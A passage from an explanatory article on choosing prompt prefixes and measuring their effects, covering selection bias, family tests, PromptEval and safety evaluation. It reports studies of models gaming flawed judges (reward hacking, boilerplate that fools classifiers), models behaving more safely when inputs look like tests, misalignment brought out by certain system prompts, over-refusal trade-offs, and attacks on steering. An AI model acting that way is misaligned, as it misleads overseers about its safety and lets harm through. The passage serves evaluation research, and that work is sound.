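| PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande (average) | +0.8 | about −0.3 | about +1.1 |
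| **All ten tasks** | **+0.5** | **+0.1** | **+0.4** |

CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA accounted for more than half of MeCo's total gain, but the standard model improved just as much on them. About three quarters of the adjusted gain comes from the last three tasks, partly because the standard model got slightly worse on those. The t of 2.4 mentioned earlier corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 across the ten tasks, which is modest evidence for a small effect.

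The two models' changes are so similar on several tasks that the addresses must affect both. A standard model is an imperfect control because it can use the word "quiz" in an address, and its ordinary web training text included many addresses. Its gains are therefore evidence that label training isn't necessary, but they don't rule out steering by meaning. Someone who only wants a useful prefix for a MeCo model can judge it by the unadjusted half-point gain.

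The large zero-shot gains lack this control, because Gao and colleagues tested factmonster.com and 4chan.org only on MeCo. The largest of those gains, 6.2 points, was on CommonsenseQA. On that benchmark, when the prompt included five worked examples, a quiz address changed the standard model's score as much as MeCo's. The same might happen without examples. The models are public, so anyone could run that comparison and also test the nonsense and plumbing addresses.

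### Why a family is stronger evidence than a winner

If factmonster.com helps because it is a trivia site, other trivia sites should help too. Suppose a developer tries five trivia sites and five plumbing sites. If the topic made no difference, a trivia site would still come first half the time, but all five trivia sites would score above all five plumbing sites only 1 time in 252. The second result would be much stronger evidence that the topic matters because it uses all ten scores.

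This calculation holds even though every site is scored on the same questions, because a lucky set of questions is as likely to favour plumbing sites as trivia sites. It applies only to those questions, and the developer has to decide which sites belong to each family before seeing any scores. Otherwise, the developer could easily justify excluding a trivia site from its family because it scored badly.

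*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how testing a family of prompts written to vary one feature can overturn an apparent pattern. The study looked for features of wording that make different models agree when they judge the same answers. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across 50 prompts, stricter instructions about output format went with higher agreement, by 0.076 per step on a four-level scale (p = 0.0007 after correction for testing several features). But in a family of prompts written to range from loose to strict wording, the increase was only 0.005 per step. Holding the other features fixed also cut the estimate to 0.031, which was no longer significant, so the stricter prompts in the full set probably differed in other ways.

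The members of a good family need to mean the same thing. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and model judges checked that each rewrite kept the original's meaning and constraints. The researchers dropped every rewrite that failed a check, leaving 262. They repaired none, and they made the cuts without looking at the tested models' answers. The same procedure would work for system prompts.

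The winner may still be useful when its family fails, because exact wording can have a real effect of its own. For example, Yang and colleagues' merged instruction scored 22 points below one with nearly the same meaning. A held-out test shows whether a particular string works. A developer who plans to reword the prefix, translate it or write similar ones needs results from a family, which show whether the prefix works because of its meaning.

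The closest thing so far to a family test of source labels is a pair of studies that happened to find similar gains. Gao and colleagues used invented quiz sites, Fan and colleagues used mostly real reference sites, and both found an average gain of about half a point. But each team matched addresses to tasks, so neither result shows how much the gain varies among suitable addresses for one task.

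### Reporting the whole distribution

Reporting only the best score in a family of prefixes brings back the winner's curse. The median and a low and a high percentile are more informative. In the earlier example of 100 equally good prefixes that differ on 6% of 1,000 items, the highest score was 1.4 points too high. The median would have almost no such bias, while the 95th percentile would be about 0.9 points too high and would still need a correction.

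Scoring 100 prefixes in full can be expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offer a cheaper method called PromptEval, which borrows from the statistics of school exams. With 100 prefixes and 1,000 items, it could work like this:

1. Collect 2,000 of the 100,000 possible answers, spread evenly so that each prefix gets 20 items and each item gets two prefixes.
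2. Fit a model in which the probability that prefix i gets item j right is 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))), where θᵢ is the prefix's quality and βⱼ is the item's difficulty.
3. Use the fitted probabilities to fill in the missing marks, then average the real and predicted marks for each prefix.
4. Sort the 100 averages and read off the percentiles.

With only twenty items per prefix, each accuracy would have a standard error of up to 11 points, so plain averages would make the prefixes look far more different than they are. PromptEval reduces this error by adjusting for the difficulty of the items each prefix was tested on. It can also estimate θᵢ from features of the text, so that one prefix's results inform the estimates for similar prefixes. On MMLU, it accurately estimated percentiles across 100 prompt templates using only as many answers as it would take to run two templates in full. Estimating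 the extreme percentiles took more answers than estimating the median.

The formula assumes that a better prefix is better on every item. A prefix that helps with science but hurts with social questions breaks this assumption, so it makes sense to fit each domain separately. The result also depends on which prefixes are in the pool. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them, and a developer could raise the median by leaving out weak ones. PromptEval also estimates scores on the benchmark's own items, so its percentiles partly reflect chance in which items the benchmark includes.

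### How much wording and format matter

Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. For most models, the best and worst templates were about 10 points apart on average within a subject. When they averaged scores over all 57 subjects, the differences were small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

Much of the 10-point spread may be chance. MMLU has about 246 questions per subject. If 100 equally good templates differed on 10% of them, chance alone would put the top and bottom scores about 7 points apart. Chance would also explain why the templates' rankings mostly disagreed from subject to subject. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the most consistent model scored only 0.45.

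*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites larger differences, of up to 76 points from formatting alone, on a different set of tasks. It also cites work by Webson and Pavlick in which models kept performing well with nonsensical instructions, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean the model followed the prompt. Larger models aren't always less sensitive to the prompt either. According to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), scores for the Llama 2 chat models varied slightly more between prompts at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, even though the average score rose.

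*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers five models, 120 tasks and 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example. It reports that some kinds of rewording, such as changes to word forms, could bring significant gains for many models. These are potential gains, so they still need a held-out test.

By contrast, the newest study, *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found that 262 reworded prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four recent models. However, each prompt had only one rewrite, and the test looked for a change in the average, so increases from some rewrites could have cancelled out decreases from others. Even if average behaviour is stable across wordings, the best of 100 wordings can still score impressively on a small benchmark.

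### A search against a random target

The last control repeats the whole search with a meaningless goal. A developer can shuffle the answer key between questions, then search against the shuffled key with the same number of candidates and the same budget. A prefix can truly help here only by favouring the most common letter, so any other gain by the winner is luck. Unlike a chance baseline computed from a finished table of marks, this control covers adaptive search, because lucky scores can influence which candidates are tried next. Its estimate of luck may still be a little low, because changing the answer to a four-option question changes the mark against a random key only half the time, and probably more often against the real one.

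Some searches target a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Researchers find a direction in those activations that seems to represent a concept, then look for text that moves the model along it. The control is to search against more than one random direction, because some random directions have consistent effects by accident. *Many Are My Names* (2026) added directions straight into a model's activations and found that 69% to 85% of random directions had no distinct effect, depending on the layer, compared with 21% to 26% of directions taken from features the model had learned. The learned features were clearly different as a group, but up to 31% of the random directions would have seemed meaningful if tested alone.

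### A small worked case: Steering Arena

Soham Padia runs Steering Arena, a non-commercial public competition. Entrants submit short strings meant to push the open model OLMo-3-32B along a "pro-human" direction. Padia derived this direction from 135 pairs of kinder and less kind responses, as he describes in *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human*. A string's score is the average change, over 16 neutral prompts, that it causes in the cosine between the model's activations and the direction.

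The leading string, an unreadable one that Jesse Li found with a gradient-based token search, scored 0.108. The best readable entry, a plain kindness instruction, scored 0.040. An unreadable string might move the activations without changing what the model writes. To test this, Padia had the model continue 50 new sentence openings about everyday friction, such as "When the new hire made a mistake, I", with and without the string. Two language models and one person then compared the continuations without knowing which ones used the string. Padia counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the two texts swapped places.

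All three raters found the text with the string kinder. The person preferred it 14 times to 2 (p = 0.004), and the average kindness score rose by 0.556 in DeepSeek's ratings and 0.796 in Claude's. Selection inflation can't explain this, because the search used only activations and the test used other prompts. Nonsense syllables and a passage of fluent Italian had no such effect, though the nonsense had only 6 words and the winning string has 19.

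Steering Arena first reported larger effects, 0.87 and 0.91, but the judges had rated the unprefixed texts again for each comparison, and their ratings drifted. DeepSeek gave the same 50 texts an average rating of 2.77 beside the winning string's output and 3.39 beside the output of the leading "anti-human" string. Using one fixed set of baseline ratings reduced DeepSeek's effect by 36% and Claude's by 13%. A noisy baseline can therefore inflate a gain even without selection.

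Padia withdrew the result for the "anti-human" string. One model judge's scores had shown a fall in kindness of 0.86 (p = 0.0005), but the person found the same text kinder 14 times to 3. The string had made the steered model repeat itself in 30 to 39 of the 50 continuations, depending on the judge, and it makes little sense to ask which of two texts is kinder when one is repeating itself. The model judges agreed with the person 81% of the time on coherent text, compared with 42% on incoherent text. An opposed prefix is therefore a useful control only if the output stays coherent.

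Repetition may also have affected the main result. The judges found loops in 12 to 14 of the 50 continuations without a prefix and in only one with the winning string. If the model judges give looping text lower kindness scores, part of the measured gain comes from better fluency. Comparing only pairs in which neither text loops would show how large that part is.

Two controls are missing. Nobody has tested the winning string with its tokens shuffled, although it contains words such as "hurt", "calm" and "misunderstanding" that could prompt gentler writing in any order. The effect did survive when Padia excluded every pair in which such a word reappeared in the output. The other missing control, which Padia calls the biggest gap, is a search against random directions. He cites published work in which strings optimised for a random target changed behaviour as much as strings optimised for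 the real one. An earlier check of about 170 entries also gives reason for caution, because none moved the model more than twice as far along the pro-human direction as along a typical random one. A plain sentence had the top score at the time, so the check doesn't cover the current winner.

The experiment shows that this string makes one model's writing about personal friction sound kinder, but it is still unclear whether the pro-human direction contributed to this effect. One way to test this would be to run 19 more searches, each against a different random direction and stopped when it reached the same score. The raters would need to judge only 950 new continuations. If the original string increased kindness more than all 19 others, the p-value would be 0.05.

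## Prefixes chosen to improve safety scores

Someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful, because it can't be checked against an answer key like a school maths question. Developers often use another model as the judge, either a classifier trained to flag harmful text or a general language model with written instructions for judging. Both make mistakes, so a search for the best safety score can select a prefix that exploits those mistakes without making the model safer. Researchers call this reward hacking or proxy exploitation, because the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants.

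### Lucky prompts and fooled judges

Suppose a model replies harmfully to 20% of the prompts in a benchmark. The benchmark's classifier misses one in ten of these replies and never flags a harmless one, so it flags 18% of all replies. A developer tries 100 prefixes on 500 of the prompts. Prefix A makes the model no safer but scores well on those 500 by chance. Prefix B makes the model open every reply with a sentence about responsible use. The rest of the reply is as harmful as before, but the classifier now misses six in ten harmful replies.

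| Prefix | Flagged, selection prompts | Flagged, fresh prompts | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| A (lucky) | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| B (fools the classifier) | 8% | 8% | 20% |

Prefix A's score drops on fresh prompts because it was inflated by ordinary selection. Prefix B still appears to work on them, but only because the classifier makes the same mistakes. Showing that B does nothing requires a different scorer, such as a person who reads the replies.

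Using more selection prompts doesn't stop the search from choosing B either. It reduces the random error in every score, which makes the search more likely to choose B for its falsely high score. Testing more candidates also raises the risk of choosing a prefix like B. If classifier errors make 1% of candidates outscore all the others, a search over 100 candidates has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them, and a search over 500 has a 99% chance.

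In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a similar result for systems that sample many replies and keep the best. They also measured the effect on 714 adversarial prompts. For each prompt, they sampled up to 256 replies from a Qwen model, discarded those that the classifier Llama Guard labelled unsafe, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A second classifier, from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, labelled 9.1% of the chosen replies harmful when there was only one to choose from, and 13.4% when there were 256.

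With a different reward model, the figure fell to 6.8% instead. So searching harder is harmful only if the replies that get past the classifier and score highest tend to be the harmful ones. Wachi and colleagues searched over replies and kept the prompt fixed, so their percentages don't apply to prefixes. They also sampled the replies independently, and suggest that an adaptive search might amplify the classifier's errors more.

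### Searches that exploited a judge

Searches over prompts can also raise a score without improving the output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser that identified which keywords raised a judge's scores. It rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those words. The score rose even though the boilerplate added nothing to the explanations.

That judge had its own selection problem. Its developers had tuned its instructions on 15 code repositories, where its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time. Across all 54 repositories, they matched 51.9% of the time. If each repository had one label, the judge matched only 16 of the 39 labels outside the tuning set, or 41%. A judge's instructions are also a kind of prefix, so they need their own held-out test.

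Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, half the multiple-choice questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the model scored only by following the hint. In another, simulated users asked whether delusional ideas were true, and the model scored by agreeing with the users who trusted AI. The third asked for a chain of linked words and a critique of the chain. The judge read both, so the model could score higher by leaving its mistakes out of the critique.

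The optimised system prompts generally raised the flawed score and lowered a second score that measured what the researchers wanted. The prompts also exploited the flaw on held-out items. But in these runs Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimiser to look for exploits, because the models that wrote the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest them. The experiment shows that a prompt search can produce such prompts, but not how often a search without that instruction would.

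It also suggests reading the winning prefix as an easy check. The prompts that caused frequent hacking often described the hack in plain language. When another model deleted those passages, the flawed score fell and the true score rose. Reading won't help with an optimised token string, and a few of the readable prompts caused hacking only indirectly.

A judge that has proved reliable in other work may not be reliable for choosing prefixes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimize a flawed score: retraining the model, choosing among its outputs and revising its prompt. In a small worked example, the behaviour each method favours depends on where the flaw is. A judge that ranks single replies well could still fail when a prefix changes the style of every reply.

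### MeCo's toxicity test

Gao and colleagues tested whether a web address could make a model's writing less toxic. They sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens, starting from either `en.wikipedia.org` or only the token that marks the beginning of a document. They scored the texts for toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million human-labeled comments.

The Wikipedia address lowered the average toxicity score of both the MeCo model and the standard model. The effect was larger on MeCo, and Gao and colleagues describe the overall reduction as several-fold. A drop that large over thousands of samples is unlikely to be luck, and Wikipedia is an obvious choice that requires no search. The standard model's score also fell, so the effect doesn't require training with labels. Wikipedia was the most common site in the training data, accounting for about one document in 400, and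 its address presumably appeared in the text of many others.

It is less clear what the reduction means, because the samples had no user prompt. A model that starts from nothing writes a random web page, which might be a quarrel on a forum. After a Wikipedia address it is more likely to write about a village or a beetle. The change of subject could account for the entire effect, as in this invented example:

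| Type of text | Toxic in either case | Share of texts, no prefix | Share of texts, Wikipedia prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | 5% | 30% | 2% |
| Everything else | 0.2% | 70% | 98% |
| **Toxic overall** | | **1.6%** | **0.3%** |

Toxicity falls more than fivefold because the model writes fewer quarrels, though the quarrels it does write are exactly as toxic as before. A hostile user has already chosen the subject, so a prefix that works by changing the subject might not help at all.

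Detoxify also measures only part of what people mean by safety. It detects insults, obscenity and similar language, so it might pass a calmly worded explanation of how to make a poison. Gao and colleagues didn't study how label training interacts with the later training that turns a model like this into an assistant.

An experiment with fixed prompts could separate a change of subject from a change in how the model responds:

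1. Write 1,000 hostile messages and 1,000 neutral ones on the same subjects.
2. Put each message after no address, after Wikipedia's, and after `stackoverflow.com`, a programming site that was almost as common in the training data.
3. Run both the MeCo model and the standard model.
4. Have judges who can't see the address mark whether each reply responds to the message and whether it is toxic.

The main result would be the share of replies that both respond to the message and avoid toxicity. If the Wikipedia address raises that share for hostile messages, it changes how the model answers them. The share would not rise if toxicity fell only because the model ignored the message and started an encyclopedia entry. An equal improvement from the programming site's address would mean that any familiar address works. If the judges' verdicts differ between conditions on 10% of messages, about 860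 hostile messages are enough to detect a gain of 3 percentage points.

A cheaper first step needs no new samples. Someone could sort the original texts by subject and compare toxicity within each subject.

### Good scores that fail in other contexts

A safety score can be accurate for the prompts in the benchmark and still be a poor guide to behavior in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on code with hidden security flaws. Such training can make a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis. Adding ordinary helpful conversations to the training data seemed to prevent this. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

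The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up only 20% of the training data, GPT-4o's rate was 22.3% and GPT-4.1's was 31.2%. For a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the rate under this system prompt to 0.41%.

Harmless system prompts could also trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", a technique meant to stop the model from behaving that way without the prompt. After training, the prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant" produced misaligned answers, which it had not done with the original model. In another experiment, the training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character, and a prompt forbidding this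 also brought out that character. A developer who adds a prefix like these to make a model safer could therefore make it less safe.

These small experiments with deliberately bad training data show that safety scores for the same model can depend heavily on the prefix, but not that ordinary models hide similar behaviour.

Fixing one safety problem can also make another worse. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used activation steering instead of a prefix to try to reduce over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The table shows results before and after steering with one common method. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, and the last column covers harmful requests inside jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

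| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | Safety score, plain harmful requests (%) | Safety score, with jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

With jailbreaks, all five steering methods lowered the safety score on all four models, by 5 to 30 points. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would see little change on most of these models. Goyal and Daumé had chosen the steering strength without using jailbreaks, based on how well the model answered harmless requests while refusing plain harmful ones. They suggest that a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request much like a harmless one, so steering the model to accept harmless requests also makes it accept jailbreaks.

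Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects more widely in *SteeringSafety*, using 18 datasets that cover nine aspects of safety. They steered models' activations to reduce false claims, reduce bias or remove refusals. Social behaviours such as flattering the user worsened most, with scores falling by up to 76%, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. A test of reasoning alone would have missed most of the damage. Some effects were hard to predict. Steering against false claims moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. It also left Llama 3.1 8B partly jailbroken, even when applied only to selected prompts.

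Neither study tested prefixes. Activation steering can push a model into internal states that no text would produce, so prefixes may have smaller or different side effects, and the studies' percentages don't apply to them. But a prefix also affects everything the model does, and a search that scores only one behaviour won't reject prefixes that make others worse.

### A control channel that users can't write to

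A hostile user can try to persuade a model to ignore its safety prefix. In *Steerable by Design* (November 2026), Castillo and colleagues tested how well MANCELLE-3B resists this. The model has a separate channel for labels. One network reads the labels and passes information to the part that writes text, which sends nothing back.

During pretraining, the model learned to rely on this channel because the labels described text it had not yet processed. The team also spliced together passages from different documents, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next.

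To steer the model towards a new concept, a user describes it in a sentence, and a small trained component turns the sentence into settings for the 844 labels. Castillo and colleagues found that the component generalises to concepts it wasn't trained on, though far from perfectly. The similarity between its settings and ones fitted to examples of the concept was 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. Looking up labels with similar descriptions scored 0.03.

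The team then attacked the steering by adding text to the user's request to try to keep the concept out of the reply. GEPA wrote some of the attacks, and a model trained for the purpose wrote others. A third kind used "soft prompts", sequences of numbers that an attacker with access to the model's weights can optimise directly. For comparison, the team trained Pythia, an open model of similar size, to follow the same kind of steering from its prompt.

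| How the concept reaches the model | Effect left after GEPA | Concepts removed by the trained attacker | Effect left after soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel, settings from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| Separate channel, settings from one sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Instruction in Pythia's prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| List of labels in Pythia's prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

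Ordinary models did much worse. When the team just told Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B to express the concept, GEPA's attacks left 26% of the effect in Qwen and 19% in SmolLM3. After the attacks, a smaller version of the new model scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, while a conventional model of about the same size, trained on the same data, scored at most 0.83.

This is the best evidence so far that training can make steering hard to undo through the prompt. The separate channel offers no special protection against attackers who can change the model's internal activations. MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for Pythia, which the team attributes to repeating MANCELLE-3B's training data nearly ten times. The tests used a language model to judge how well a concept survived, and most of the concepts had nothing to do with safety. Someone would still have to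 find label settings that make the model safe.

### Prefixes that make a prompt look like a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models and found that 24 distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. The best model would rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one about 71% of the time.

The framing of a request also affected how safely the models behaved. Presenting requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 points. Changing the framing had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons on HarmBench and increased compliance by up to 30 points. About seven of the 140 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and the largest of so many effects is probably inflated. Nayan and colleagues also found that recognising a test and behaving differently in one don't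 always go together, so a single awareness score is a poor guide to how safe a model will be in use.

If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, a search for the best safety score will favour prefixes that make the input look like one. Such a prefix could pass both a held-out test and a second judge, because the replies are in fact safer. It might also work in everyday use, as long as the model keeps treating the conversation as a test. But real conversations contain evidence that they are not tests, such as a long history, a customer's files or working software tools. The benefit could therefore disappear in situations where the model is able to do real harm.

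Two extra prefixes would help to check whether the winning prefix raises the safety score by making the model recognise a test. One would look like part of a test but have no safety content, for example "Question 14 of 200." The other would be the winner's safety instruction, reworded to avoid the language of exams and benchmarks. If the exam-like line raises the score about as much as the winner does and the reworded instruction doesn't, test recognition probably explains the gain. The developer should also compare the winner's effect on benchmark prompts with its effect on realistic conversations that include files and tools.

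### The minimum test for a safety prefix

A developer should fix the prefix first, then compare it with the starting prompt on held-out items in at least four ways:

| Check | What to run | Result that counts against the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge | A scorer that played no part in the search, plus people reading a sample of replies without knowing which had the prefix | The gain shrinks or disappears |
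| Other contexts | Jailbreaks, coding tasks, tasks with software tools, long conversations | Harmful replies are no rarer, or become more common |
| Capability | Ordinary benchmarks for the work the model has to do | Accuracy falls by more than a limit set in advance |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | The model refuses more of them |

The second judge should differ from the first as much as possible, because two similar models may make the same mistakes. The human readers should look especially at replies where the judges disagree. If the second judge's scores are used in choosing a prefix, they can't also be used to test it, and the same is true of scores on a held-out set.

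Detecting rare failures requires many samples. If a model gives no harmful replies in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At the 0.41% rate that remained in GPT-4o after its extra training, a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. The tester would also have to think of using the coding prompt.

The over-refusal check matters because a prefix that makes the model refuse everything gets a perfect safety score. Even a moderate rise in refusals can outweigh the benefit when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a prefix cuts the share of these that the model answers from 10% to 2% but raises refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 8%. The prefix prevents 8 harmful answers and causes 495 more refusals of harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are instructions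 for making weapons, but probably not if they are only mildly rude.
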